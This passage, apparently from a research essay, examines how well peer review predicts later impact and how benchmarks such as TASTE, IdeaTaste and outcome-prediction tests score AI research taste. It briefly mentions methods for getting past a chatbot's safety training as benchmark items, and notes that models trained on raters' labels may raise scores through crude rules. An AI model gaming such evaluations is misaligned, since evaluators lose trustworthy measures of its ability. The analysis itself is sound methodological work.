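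Better-scored grants also had bigger budgets, and the link with top papers disappeared when the 2015 analysis counted papers per million dollars. Li and Agha had instead adjusted for award size, and the link between scores and citations stayed the same. Both results can be true if doubling a grant's budget less than doubles its output, since large grants would then look worse per dollar even if reviewers had chosen well.

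*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a natural experiment at the same institute. Extra money from the 2009 economic stimulus let the institute fund 165 grants that had missed the cutoff, alongside 458 that had met it. The two groups had similar citation impact per dollar. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that panels can reliably spot the best projects, though the samples were too small to prove that the cutoff was arbitrary.

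### What happens when only the winners are observed

All these NIH studies follow only funded grants, so range restriction should make the scores look less predictive than they are. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue that the problem is severe enough to invalidate such studies. Both worked at the NIH center that manages most of the agency's peer review. They examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of the funded applications had scored 30 or better.

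We can calculate how much this matters if scores and outcomes are jointly normal. Let ρ be the correlation over all applicants and s² the fraction of the variance in scores that remains after selection. The correlation among the winners is then

r = ρs / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²s²)

Keeping only the top fifth of a normal distribution leaves about 22% of its variance, so s is about 0.47. If the correlation over all applicants is 0.40, then

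r = (0.40 × 0.47) / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.16 × 0.22) ≈ 0.20

Half of the correlation disappears although the reviewers are exactly as good as before. In the top tenth it would be 0.18.

In practice, the correlation can fall further than the formula predicts. Lindner and Nakamura cite a test for choosing trainee pilots, whose scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training. The psychologist Thorndike found a correlation of only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores, while the formula predicts about 0.34.

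Lindner and Nakamura found that the NIH's institutes chose about 15% of the funded applications out of order, passing over ones with better scores. The institutes also negotiated with applicants to fix problems reviewers had found, and cut budgets and durations most for the grants with the worst scores. If the institutes pick the most promising of the poorly scored proposals and then improve them, those grants will do better than their scores suggest. Li and Agha saw signs of this in the roughly 1% of grants with scores worse than 50, which did better than the trend predicted.

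According to Lindner and Nakamura, a proper test would fund projects at random across the whole range of scores and carry them out as proposed. That is the right standard, but the existing studies still have some value because we know that range restriction and selective rescue both lower the correlation. Any remaining effect of reputation would raise it.

### What became of the NeurIPS papers

Conferences come closer to Lindner and Nakamura's standard because rejection doesn't stop a paper from appearing elsewhere. Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations to its submissions. They took logarithms of the citation counts so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' average quality scores had a correlation of 0.051 with this measure (standard error 0.049), so they found no clear relationship.

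Cortes and Lawrence then searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, most of them published in other venues. Among those, the correlation was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038. They concluded that reviewers are better at recognizing weak papers than strong ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Range restriction explains part of the difference between accepted and rejected papers. NeurIPS accepted about the top quarter of submissions, and scores vary much less among those papers than among the rejected ones, which lowers the correlation. If the correlation among rejected papers is 0.22, the range-restriction formula gives about 0.29 for all submissions and 0.15 for accepted papers. The observed correlation for accepted papers is 0.05, which is lower than 0.15 but by less than two standard errors. Reviewers may be worse at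 judging strong papers, but the data from this one conference don't establish that.

In larger samples, the correlation among accepted papers is small but not zero. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared average review scores with citations per month, also on a log scale, and found correlations between 0.085 and 0.103 for NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023, and 0.148 for 4,920 ICLR papers. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a study of AI-assisted reviewing, found lower correlations among accepted papers than among rejected papers that were later published, and attributed the difference to the narrower range of scores among accepted papers.

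The table shows estimates of what each correlation would be across all submissions, calculated by applying the range-restriction formula in reverse. The estimates assume that selection depended only on the scores and that ICLR accepted about 30% of submissions.

| Sample | Correlation found | Part of the range | Implied correlation over all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH grants scored 20 or better | 0.09 | top fifth | 0.19 |
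| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 0.05 | top quarter | 0.10 |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected but found | 0.22 | bottom three quarters | 0.29 |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023, accepted | about 0.09 | top quarter | 0.18 |
| ICLR 2018–2023, accepted | 0.15 | top 30% | 0.28 |

The estimates all fall between 0.1 and 0.3, even though some are for biology grants and others for machine-learning papers. That fits a systematic review of 105 studies, cited by Wang, which concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance.

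### Lone supporters and authors

Even if the average score correlates weakly with later impact, a few reviewers could have excellent taste but be outvoted by their colleagues. Some funders are acting on this possibility. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden gives each reviewer a vote that can guarantee funding for one proposal, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of a similar "golden ticket".

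Wang tested the idea on 10,625 submissions that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, comparing two ways the conference could have accepted 10% more papers each year. One chose the rejected papers with the highest average scores, and the other chose those that one reviewer liked much more than the rest did. The papers with the highest averages ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09), while choosing by lone support did about as well as choosing at random. Wang could trace citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and a reviewer who has just one golden ticket might use it more carefully than an ordinary score. Still, these results show no sign that a lone enthusiast usually judges a paper better than the other reviewers do.

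Authors may predict the impact of their own papers better than reviewers do. Su, Collina and colleagues (2026), in *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review*, asked researchers with several submissions to ICML 2023, another large machine-learning conference, to rank their own papers before seeing any reviews. Over the next 16 months, the papers they ranked first got twice as many citations as those they ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors.

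As with the NIH grants, the averages differed greatly, but the rankings predicted individual cases only weakly. When Su and colleagues used the rankings to predict which quarter of papers would be cited most, 31.8% of the picks were right, compared with 30.7% using review scores and about 26% expected from random picks. Among accepted papers, the rankings were right 26.1% of the time, hardly better than chance. Authors might also promote their favorite papers more, although the difference in averages remained when Su and colleagues excluded self-citations.

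### How much noisy reviewing explains

Unreliability in reviewers' scores also lowers their correlation with later impact, an effect called attenuation. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, one reviewer's score has a reliability of about 0.5, so its correlation with true quality can be at most √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

Reliability seems to have fallen since then. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027. That would lower the ceiling for one reviewer from 0.52 to 0.44. Fewer papers received clearly high scores and more scored near the cutoff, so the same amount of disagreement between reviewers made papers harder to tell apart. Careless reviewing doesn't seem to be the cause, at least up to 2025, because reviewers of the same paper disagreed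 no more than before.

Noise and range restriction together can't explain correlations as low as those at NeurIPS. A score that had a correlation of 0.71 with citations over all submissions would have a correlation of 0.44 in the top quarter. If citations were also half noise, the correlation in the top quarter would be about 0.27. Cortes and Lawrence found 0.05, and the larger later samples gave about 0.09. Much of what reviewers agree on must therefore be something other than what gets a paper cited.

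More agreement between reviewers wouldn't necessarily help them select better papers. In 2025, authors' replies and reviewers' discussions raised the correlation between two reviews of an ICLR paper from 0.15 to 0.33. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated score changes like these without giving the reviewers any new information. Agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that deserved a place fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies can correct a reviewer's mistakes, so the real effect may be better than the simulated one.

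### Citations are a flawed outcome

Reviewers might be judging well by a standard that citations don't measure. NeurIPS asked its 2014 reviewers for a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether a paper could have a major impact. Among accepted papers, this judgment correlated with citations at 0.16, about three times the correlation for the quality score. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use and cite.

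Lindner and Nakamura are more critical of citations. They argue that scientists cite papers that help persuade readers, so striking positive results get more citations than equally relevant studies that found little. A careful negative result that saves ten other groups a year of work might get almost no citations. Even papers with more than 1,000 citations often can't be reproduced. Popular fields also attract more citations regardless of quality. When Hoepner and colleagues split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation between citations and review scores grew in some fields and vanished in others.

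Acceptance can also increase citations, because a paper at a famous conference gets more readers and a grant pays for work that might not otherwise happen. This is why Li and Agha compared funded grants only with one another. Comparing accepted and rejected work avoids range restriction, but it can't separate the reviewers' foresight from the benefits of being chosen.

Reviewers' scores may not predict impact any better when impact is measured differently. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research (2026)* measured disruptiveness, roughly how far a paper turns later work in a new direction. Across 8,586 accepted and 13,716 rejected ICLR papers, average disruptiveness was almost the same, and rejected papers were slightly more likely to be in the top tenth. Review scores had essentially no correlation with disruptiveness. Range restriction can't explain the similarity between accepted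 and rejected papers, but a disruptiveness measure that was mostly noise would give the same result.

Ideally, research taste would be judged by how much a project improved later research, compared with what else the same people could have done. Citations measure this only indirectly. They are an even less direct measure of what an AI company wants, since it may never publish its most valuable result. Benchmarks that score AI systems by how well they predict citations have the same flaws.

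### From reviewing to choosing experiments

A grant reviewer usually judges someone else's finished plan only once, and *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review* notes that applicants typically get no chance to revise it. Any results arrive years later, and the reviewer rarely has a reason to check them, so even a talented reviewer would find it hard to get better at judging proposals.

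An experimenter working on a fixed problem repeatedly chooses what to try and often sees a result within hours. Each result shows whether the last guess was right and changes what is worth trying next. Success usually means a measured improvement rather than popularity, and the experimenter can often test the rejected options too.

The model of choosing one idea from ten shows how much fast feedback helps. A forecaster with ρ = 0.2, about the level the peer-review studies imply, can expect a payoff of 0.31 from running the best-looking idea. If trial runs are cheap and accurate, the same forecaster can try the five best-looking ideas and keep the best one, which raises the expected payoff to about 1.3. A forecaster who could run only one idea would need a ρ of about 0.84 to match that.

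Weak foresight in peer review therefore doesn't imply that people or AI systems that can experiment quickly will get poor results. But it does make taste harder to measure, because a good result may depend more on the number of trials than on the judgment behind them.

The statistical problems carry over more directly. Range restriction affects records of completed experiments as much as lists of funded grants. Random variation between training runs also lowers the correlation between forecasts and measured gains. If half of the variance in the measured gains is noise, even perfect forecasts of the true gains will correlate at only 0.71 with the measured ones. Experimenters can reduce this noise by repeating runs, but no one can reduce the noise in seven years of citations that way.

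Problem selection has few of these advantages. A researcher choosing a direction for the next three years knows more about the plan than a grant reviewer does, but gets feedback almost as slowly. If experts predict outcomes at this scale as poorly as the peer-review studies suggest, an AI might not need much foresight to match them, but it would be hard to show that it had. Suppose a human expert's forecasts correlate with project outcomes at 0.3 and an AI's at 0.2. If each judges a separate set of projects, each set needs about 470 projects with known outcomes for the expert to have a 95% chance of showing the higher correlation. The NIH funds enough projects for such a comparison, but an AI company that picks a handful of research directions a year does not.

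## Benchmarks that score AI against human judgement and later papers

It can take years to find out whether a research problem was a good choice, so evaluators usually score the choice against a substitute for the outcome. Some benchmarks measure how often an AI agrees with experienced researchers, and others compare its choices with the papers that people later wrote or cited. Both methods are practical enough to cover problem selection as well as experiment selection, but both can reward an AI for things other than taste.

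### How TASTE got researchers to agree

TASTE uses AI safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. To create the proposals, Baig and colleagues started with 93 that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated them, such as why defenses against malicious instructions do well in tests but fail against new attacks in real use. The team chose 45 questions, including some of its own. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and automated filters cut these to three per question, leaving 135 in total.

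One of the filters favored proposals that resembled the human-written ones. The team thought this raised quality but reduced novelty. An idea that looks odd today but later proves important therefore had little chance of getting into the benchmark.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). For each question, four of them first scored the proposals alone and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their answers. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it.

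Baig and colleagues tested the labels by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. The table covers proposals written for the same question and leaves out ties.

| Preferences | Comparisons | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 328 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 285 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 70 | 59% |
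| Strong confidence, after discussion | 58 | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 18 | 83% |

Discussion did not make the researchers agree more overall. Agreement rose only for the judgments they felt strongly about afterwards, from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues attribute part of this rise to the discussion, because averaging two partners' earlier scores produced only 57% agreement. But the samples are small, and the rise is only about one standard error. The results show more clearly that researchers had some idea which of their judgments others would share.

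The final benchmark keeps only pairs in which one researcher felt strongly about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals can be written for different questions, since all proposals are scored on the same scale. Four proposals appeared between 21 and 40 times each, so Baig and colleagues capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels 77% of the time, but that estimate often compares one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. For the 50 pairs where the same other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

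An AI model sorted 129 disagreements between researchers in the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and tractability differently. Another 17% came from misreading a proposal, 9% from not knowing about earlier work, 6% from confusing text and 5% from doubts about whether a proposal answered the question. The rest had other causes.

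More time or clearer writing could therefore have prevented about a third of the disagreements. More than two fifths came from differences in taste or in beliefs that only an experiment could settle. A better procedure can remove the first group, but removing the rest would mean deciding whose taste is right.

### What the models' scores show

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched 41%. These numbers look like a ranking, but 92 pairs are too few to support one. A model that guesses gets 50% on average, with a standard deviation of

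√(0.25 / 92) ≈ 5.2 points

The 95% margin is about ±10 points, so a guessing model would usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. The models' scores averaged 52% with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored higher than Opus 5, a flagship from July 2026.

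Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not guessing. Its score rose with more reasoning effort, from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. But when Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead of a prediction of a particular researcher's preference, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, ahead of Fable 5. A benchmark meant to show whether an AI has crossed a threshold shouldn't depend this much on the wording of the question.

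Repeated proposals make the margin even wider. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them can lose up to 11 points. If a model's ten answers about each of these proposals were all right or all wrong together, and its other answers were independent, the margin would be ±23 points. That is the extreme case, so the true margin is somewhere between the earlier figure and ±23. On the 52 pairs without these proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the estimate for researchers fell to 70%, so the gap between them shrank from 17 points to 8.

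Two of the ten raters set most of the labels, because only some researchers reported strong confidence and used the extremes of the scale. One set 38 of the 92 labels, another set 27, and four set none. Other researchers checked the labels, but a model's score could still depend heavily on how closely its judgements match those two people's preferences.

Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by as much as 25 points, and the models most affected tended to score worse, even though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. Models also gave too much weight to the question. They were told to judge a proposal's merits rather than how well it answered the question, but in pairs that shared a question, 42% of their explanations relied mainly on how well the proposal answered it. Hiding the question raised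 five leading models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points. With the question shown, Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs from different questions and only 31% on pairs that shared one. Only 18 pairs share a question, but they are the closest in TASTE to a team's choice between two approaches to the same problem.

Another result suggests that the models sometimes recognised what the researchers valued but gave it less weight. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The models' answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but had little relation to the models' own preferences, which mostly followed importance. Under the usual assumption that the variables are normally distributed, always choosing the proposal that Opus 4.8 considered more novel would match about 70% of the labels. Opus 4.8's actual choices matched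 55%. Giving novelty less weight might reflect poor taste or a reasonable preference that two influential raters did not share.

Giving a model examples of the researchers' earlier judgments raised some scores. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 66%. But the models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training a model on such data could therefore raise its score without improving its judgment of research.

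TASTE doesn't show that a model has worse judgment than one researcher who reads a proposal for six minutes. Readers pointed out that the researchers had talked to one another while each model worked alone, and a member of the team conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Researchers working alone agreed with each other only 53% of the time, although on harder comparisons.

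Models still show modest skill on a larger benchmark, which has less statistical noise. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, leaving out the results. They asked 12 models whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis, and compared the answers with the soundness scores ICLR reviewers had given the full papers. On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones.

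Telling the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong reduced false approvals to 20%, but the models then recognized only 36% of the sound proposals. Average accuracy across sound and unsound proposals was 59% with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones, so the strict instructions made the models less willing to approve proposals but barely changed how well they told good from bad. Reviewers had seen results that the models hadn't, so Ho and colleagues also had researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing those results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers thought unsound.

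### Why agreement with people has a ceiling

Benchmarks like TASTE count every disagreement with the researchers' labels as the model's mistake. Even a perfect score is therefore evidence only that a model can reproduce the researchers' preferences, and the benchmark can't show whether a model has better taste than they do.

A simple model shows how low the ceiling may be. Suppose each researcher picks the truly better proposal with probability a, and their errors are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability

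a² + (1 − a)²

This equals 77% when a is about 0.87. An AI with perfect taste would disagree with the label whenever the person who set it was wrong, so it would score 87%. It would beat an ordinary researcher by 10 points, about the benchmark's margin of error.

The problem is worse if researchers make the same mistakes. Suppose they share a wrong preference in one pair out of ten, perhaps because they all admire a technique that later fails. An AI with perfect taste would then score about 79%, hardly more than an ordinary researcher. If they shared a wrong preference in more than 13% of pairs, the AI would score lower than the researcher. An evaluator looking only at agreement couldn't tell whether an AI's taste was worse or better than the experts'.

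Benchmarks that measure what an experiment achieved, such as Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, don't have this ceiling, because an AI can get a better result than the experts did.

Filtering for agreement adds a second limit. After discussion, only 18 of the 285 comparisons between proposals for the same question involved both strong confidence and a two-point gap. Where confidence was weak or medium, the researchers agreed no more often than chance. Dropping those pairs makes sense if the aim is reliable answers, but a team choosing what to work on rarely needs help rejecting a plainly bad proposal. It needs taste most when several plausible options divide its members. SoundnessBench has the same limit, because Ho and colleagues removed papers with middling scores or strong disagreement among reviewers. They kept about 3% of the submissions they began with.

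However, contested choices may not contain much hidden taste. When one ICLR reviewer liked a rejected paper far more than the others did, the paper later did no better than a random rejected paper. Many disagreements may be noise. A benchmark that excludes contested cases can't measure whether they reflect noise or insight, and the superhuman AI researcher milestone depends on that difference.

Keeping the contested cases also carries a risk, because noisy judgements can make AI and human work look equally good. Baig and colleagues also asked researchers to compare AI-written proposals with reworded human ones. The AI proposals won about half of the comparisons, but the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time, so almost any two kinds of proposal would have tied.

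The results were less favourable in a small trial within a real selection process. In December 2025, the team secretly entered two AI-written proposals, which people had picked from 40, in the first round for the Fellows Program. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

### Judging a choice by how the work turned out

Anthropic's comparison of next steps, described earlier, tries to avoid the ceiling by giving the judge the outcome of each real session. The comparison used 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026. The success rate of Anthropic's models against the researchers rose from 51% (Opus 4.5) to 64% (Mythos Preview) in five months.

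With 129 moments, each score has a margin of error of about ±8 or 9 points. The 13-point rise is about twice its standard error even if we treat the two results as independent, so the improvement is probably real. This is stronger statistical evidence of progress than anything in TASTE. The moments also come from real work, such as finding out why a model did badly on a benchmark, rather than from short proposals that nobody planned to carry out.

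The test includes only moments when the researcher took a detour, so the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose researchers take a detour at one decision in five. If the AI has the better idea in 64% of those cases but in only 25% of the others, it beats the human at about 33% of all decisions. A fair comparison would need a random sample of decisions, including the researchers' good ones.

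Hindsight also helps the AI. The judge sees the researcher's idea fail but never the AI's, so a suggestion that is merely different may look better than it was. The judge is also a Claude model, like the models it scores, and may rate their reasoning too highly. These biases matter less for comparing models with each other, as Anthropic does, than for comparing them with people.

The design could be useful for experiment selection if evaluators ran the AI's suggestion as well as the human's. This would often be practical, because many sessions concern small failures that take only hours to investigate.

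### Rewarding an AI for predicting citations

An evaluator can use published papers as the answer key instead of asking experts. Papers are plentiful, come from thousands of researchers, and show what those researchers chose to work on. A model can't have memorized the answers if the papers came out after its training ended.

TastyBench (2025) tests whether models can rank papers by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. It uses 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, with citation velocity measured over 15 months. Models read a short description of each paper's core idea and chose between papers in pairs, and TastyBench turned the choices into a ranking. The rankings from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 had little relation to citation velocity. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it was given each paper's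 full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results.

The low scores are weak evidence that these models lacked taste. The benchmark included only papers with at least 20 citations, and this range restriction hides much of any skill the models had at spotting failures. With 38 papers, a correlation near zero also has a margin of error of roughly ±0.3. No people took the test, so we don't know whether an expert could have done better from a description only a few sentences long.

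A high score would be just as hard to interpret. Citations reflect quality only weakly, and a model could predict them from which topics are fashionable. If a topic's popularity correlates at 0.3 with its papers' later citations, a model that uses only popularity will pick the more-cited paper in about 60% of random pairs. Memorization could also raise the score, because a model released in late 2025 was probably trained on papers that cite the work from early 2024 and may have memorized which of it became famous.

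*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong and colleagues, 2026), which Baig and colleagues group with TastyBench, also relies on citations. HindSight, as Ho and colleagues describe it, scores ideas by later citations and publication venues. Venues depend on the opinions of conference reviewers, so including them adds the noise described earlier. Training a model on citations or venues may teach it to recognize what a research community will reward. That helps someone who wants to write a popular paper, but an AI company wants to know which experiment will improve its next model.

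### Rewarding an AI for choosing what people chose

Other benchmarks test whether an AI would have done the same research as a paper, regardless of how successful the paper was. One covers four AI safety papers from 2026. It shows a model each paper's main finding, hides the other experiments, and asks the model to propose up to 64 of its own. Another AI then counts how many of the hidden experiments the model proposed.

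The results depended more on the paper than on the model. Seven models together recovered all eight hidden experiments from one paper, but only two of seven hidden experiments from another. Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as the more capable Fable 5 on all four papers. This could mean that greater general ability doesn't bring better research taste, but each result comes from just four attempts on a single paper.

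Allowing 64 proposals also removes most of the need to choose. A team with computing time for one run needs to know which proposal to try first, and a long list of every standard check can score well without identifying it. The test gives no credit for a good experiment that the paper's authors didn't think of, so it has the same ceiling as TASTE. Memory of the papers also complicates the results. An early check suggested that two models remembered one of the papers, but a reader pointed out that one of those models was released before the paper. The evidence was apparently just the models' statements that they recognized it.

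In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to whole research communities. They collected papers published up to the end of 2025 in four fields: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (AI that predicts how an environment will change) and automated research. They had six language models search these papers and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published between January and August 2026.

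One measure scores the similarity of two documents as the number of sources they both cite divided by the number that at least one cites. For example, two papers with 30 references each and 10 in common have a similarity of 10/50, or 0.2. Zhong and colleagues match each proposal with the most similar human paper and each human paper with the most similar proposal, then combine the two average similarities. A set of proposals therefore scores well only if it resembles human work and covers the whole field.

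The other measure compares ideas. An AI judge checks whether a proposal and a paper share a type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan, and rarer matches count for more. Both scores are divided by the human level, which is how well the 2026 papers match one another. The AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level on sources and 18% on ideas.

The human level partly reflects fashion, news and a larger pool of papers, so these figures don't mean that the models have a quarter or a fifth of a human researcher's taste. Researchers who publish in August 2026 have read that spring's papers and seen the same new AI systems released, which gives them shared topics that no one could have found in the 2025 literature. Each field also had between 1,136 and 5,188 human papers but only 300 proposals in each AI population. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of pool size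 by enlarging some AI populations up to 17-fold. Matching rose slowly and then leveled off far below the human level, so pool size explains only part of the gap.

Remembering papers from training doesn't seem to have helped the models. Four of the six might have seen some of the papers they had to match, but the two that finished training before 2026 matched more ideas, reaching 26% of the human level against 14% for the other four.

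Eleven reviewers also judged 192 documents, half AI proposals and half human papers, without being told which were which. The AI proposals averaged 39 out of 100 overall and the human papers 49. The gap in expected success was larger, at 20 points. Reviewers suspected AI authorship for 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers, so the test wasn't fully blind, and some of the gap may reflect a dislike of AI writing.

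The reviews give a stronger reason to doubt that matching measures taste. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but reviewers gave it the highest rating, 46.9. Proposals with a human counterpart scored 39 overall, and those without one scored 38. Unmatched proposals did have lower expected success, 47 against 54, which is the main evidence for Zhong and colleagues' view that they are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. Even so, ranking the models by matching gives nearly the opposite order from ranking them by reviewers' ratings.

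Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI finds the directions a community works on more easily than the concrete approaches it takes. The table shows how often human papers had a match on each part of an idea, averaged over the four fields and, for the models, over four prompting methods.

| Part of the idea | Matched by other human papers | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
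| Problem | 24% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Motivation | 36% | 12% | 2.7% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

Both models and people match problems far more often than approaches, because a problem is a broader category. Relative to the human level, Llama 4 Scout is about as far behind on problems as on approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matches less than a tenth as many problems as human papers do, and it falls much further behind as the idea gets more specific. Both models are therefore already behind people at the choice of problem.

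In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist and found a different weakness. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Both results can be true because a good study design need not resemble any that people later published. An AI that found a better way to study a familiar problem would do well in Hall and Myers's comparison but get no credit for its approach on IdeaTaste.

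## Benchmarks that score AI against experimental results

An evaluator can also find out which of two ideas is better by carrying out both, so the measurement isn't limited by the accuracy of expert labels. Some benchmarks test whether models can predict published results, which avoids the cost of new experiments. In others, people or AI agents carry out each idea.

### Predicting which of two ideas will work

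Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave AI models a research goal and two methods for reaching it, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training. The models had to predict which method had won on more of the benchmarks in a published comparison. The pairs came from papers at leading AI conferences, with 6,000 for training and 1,585 for testing. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers. The share of sampled labels in which they found mistakes fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checks to 2.5% in the fourth.

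The best system was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on the 6,000 pairs and gave summaries of relevant earlier papers. It got 77% of the test pairs right. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% with the same summaries, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing.

That description may be too harsh. Each model was shown every pair twice, with the order of the methods swapped, and got credit only if it picked the winner both times. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%. If GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent answers on a fifth of the pairs, a score of 52% would mean it was right about 65% of the rest. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but some of the gain may have come from making the model more consistent.

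Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 researchers in language processing on 45 of the test pairs. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), while the fine-tuned system was right for 29 (64.4%).

A difference of seven pairs is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, so the evidence that the system beat the experts is only suggestive. The evidence that the experts found the task very hard is stronger. On average they sided with their own majority 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected from five people guessing at random. Choosing the best-performing researcher for each topic after the fact raised the human score to only 60%.

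Wen and colleagues tried to keep the system from seeing the answers in advance. In every test pair, at least one of the two methods came out after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's knowledge ends, and the system could search only for papers from before that date. They also kept results out of the descriptions. Because papers usually report that their own method wins, a model could still do well just by spotting the newer one, but Wen and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate when the newer method lost as when it won.

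They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialized method, and kept 289 that they could test. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when a shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser. The system may therefore use some of these shortcuts, but none accounts for most of its accuracy.

The cleanest test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, and the system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

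In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got similar accuracy from a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by benchmark score until it shut down. Each question concerns one benchmark, and a model again has to give the right answer in both orders. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, from 20% to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning.

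This test gives weaker evidence of foresight than Wen and colleagues' test. Mule and colleagues let no method appear in both the training and test pairs, but they deliberately gave the two sets a similar mix of publication years. The models may therefore have read about the test results during their original training. A leaderboard can also span many years, so a model could often pick the winner by recognizing which method used more modern techniques. Most of the fine-tuned models did favor newer methods in the pairs with the largest performance gaps.

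Scores fell sharply when the questions changed. On 705 pairs from outside language processing, all involving papers from 2024 or later, the model that had scored 77.1% got 45.7%. GPT-5 got 46.0%, and a version that Mule and colleagues had trained to explain its answers did best, with 49.1%. On Wen and colleagues' test set, the best of the small models scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with GPT-4.1's 51.4% before fine-tuning, but Wen and colleagues' own fine-tuned system had scored 77%. We would expect this pattern if much of the skill is local, as skeptics of taste argue.

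The explanations didn't always reflect how the models made their predictions. One version learned to justify its choices by calling a method "more recent", although the descriptions included no dates. Wen and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 scored 48% when trained to write out its reasoning first, compared with 77% when trained only on the outcomes. A model can apparently learn to recognize promising methods without being able to explain why they are promising.

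Predictions like these would help a team choose which experiments to run. In the earlier model of ten candidate ideas, an accuracy of 77% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.75, which makes the best-looking idea worth 1.15. At 64%, ρ is about 0.44 and the best-looking idea is worth 0.67. But these benchmarks include only methods that somebody thought worth finishing and publishing, and a team's own list will include many that nobody would publish. The predicted winner is also not always the best experiment to run, because a team that is already confident of a result may learn more by testing something uncertain.

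### How ratings change once someone does the work

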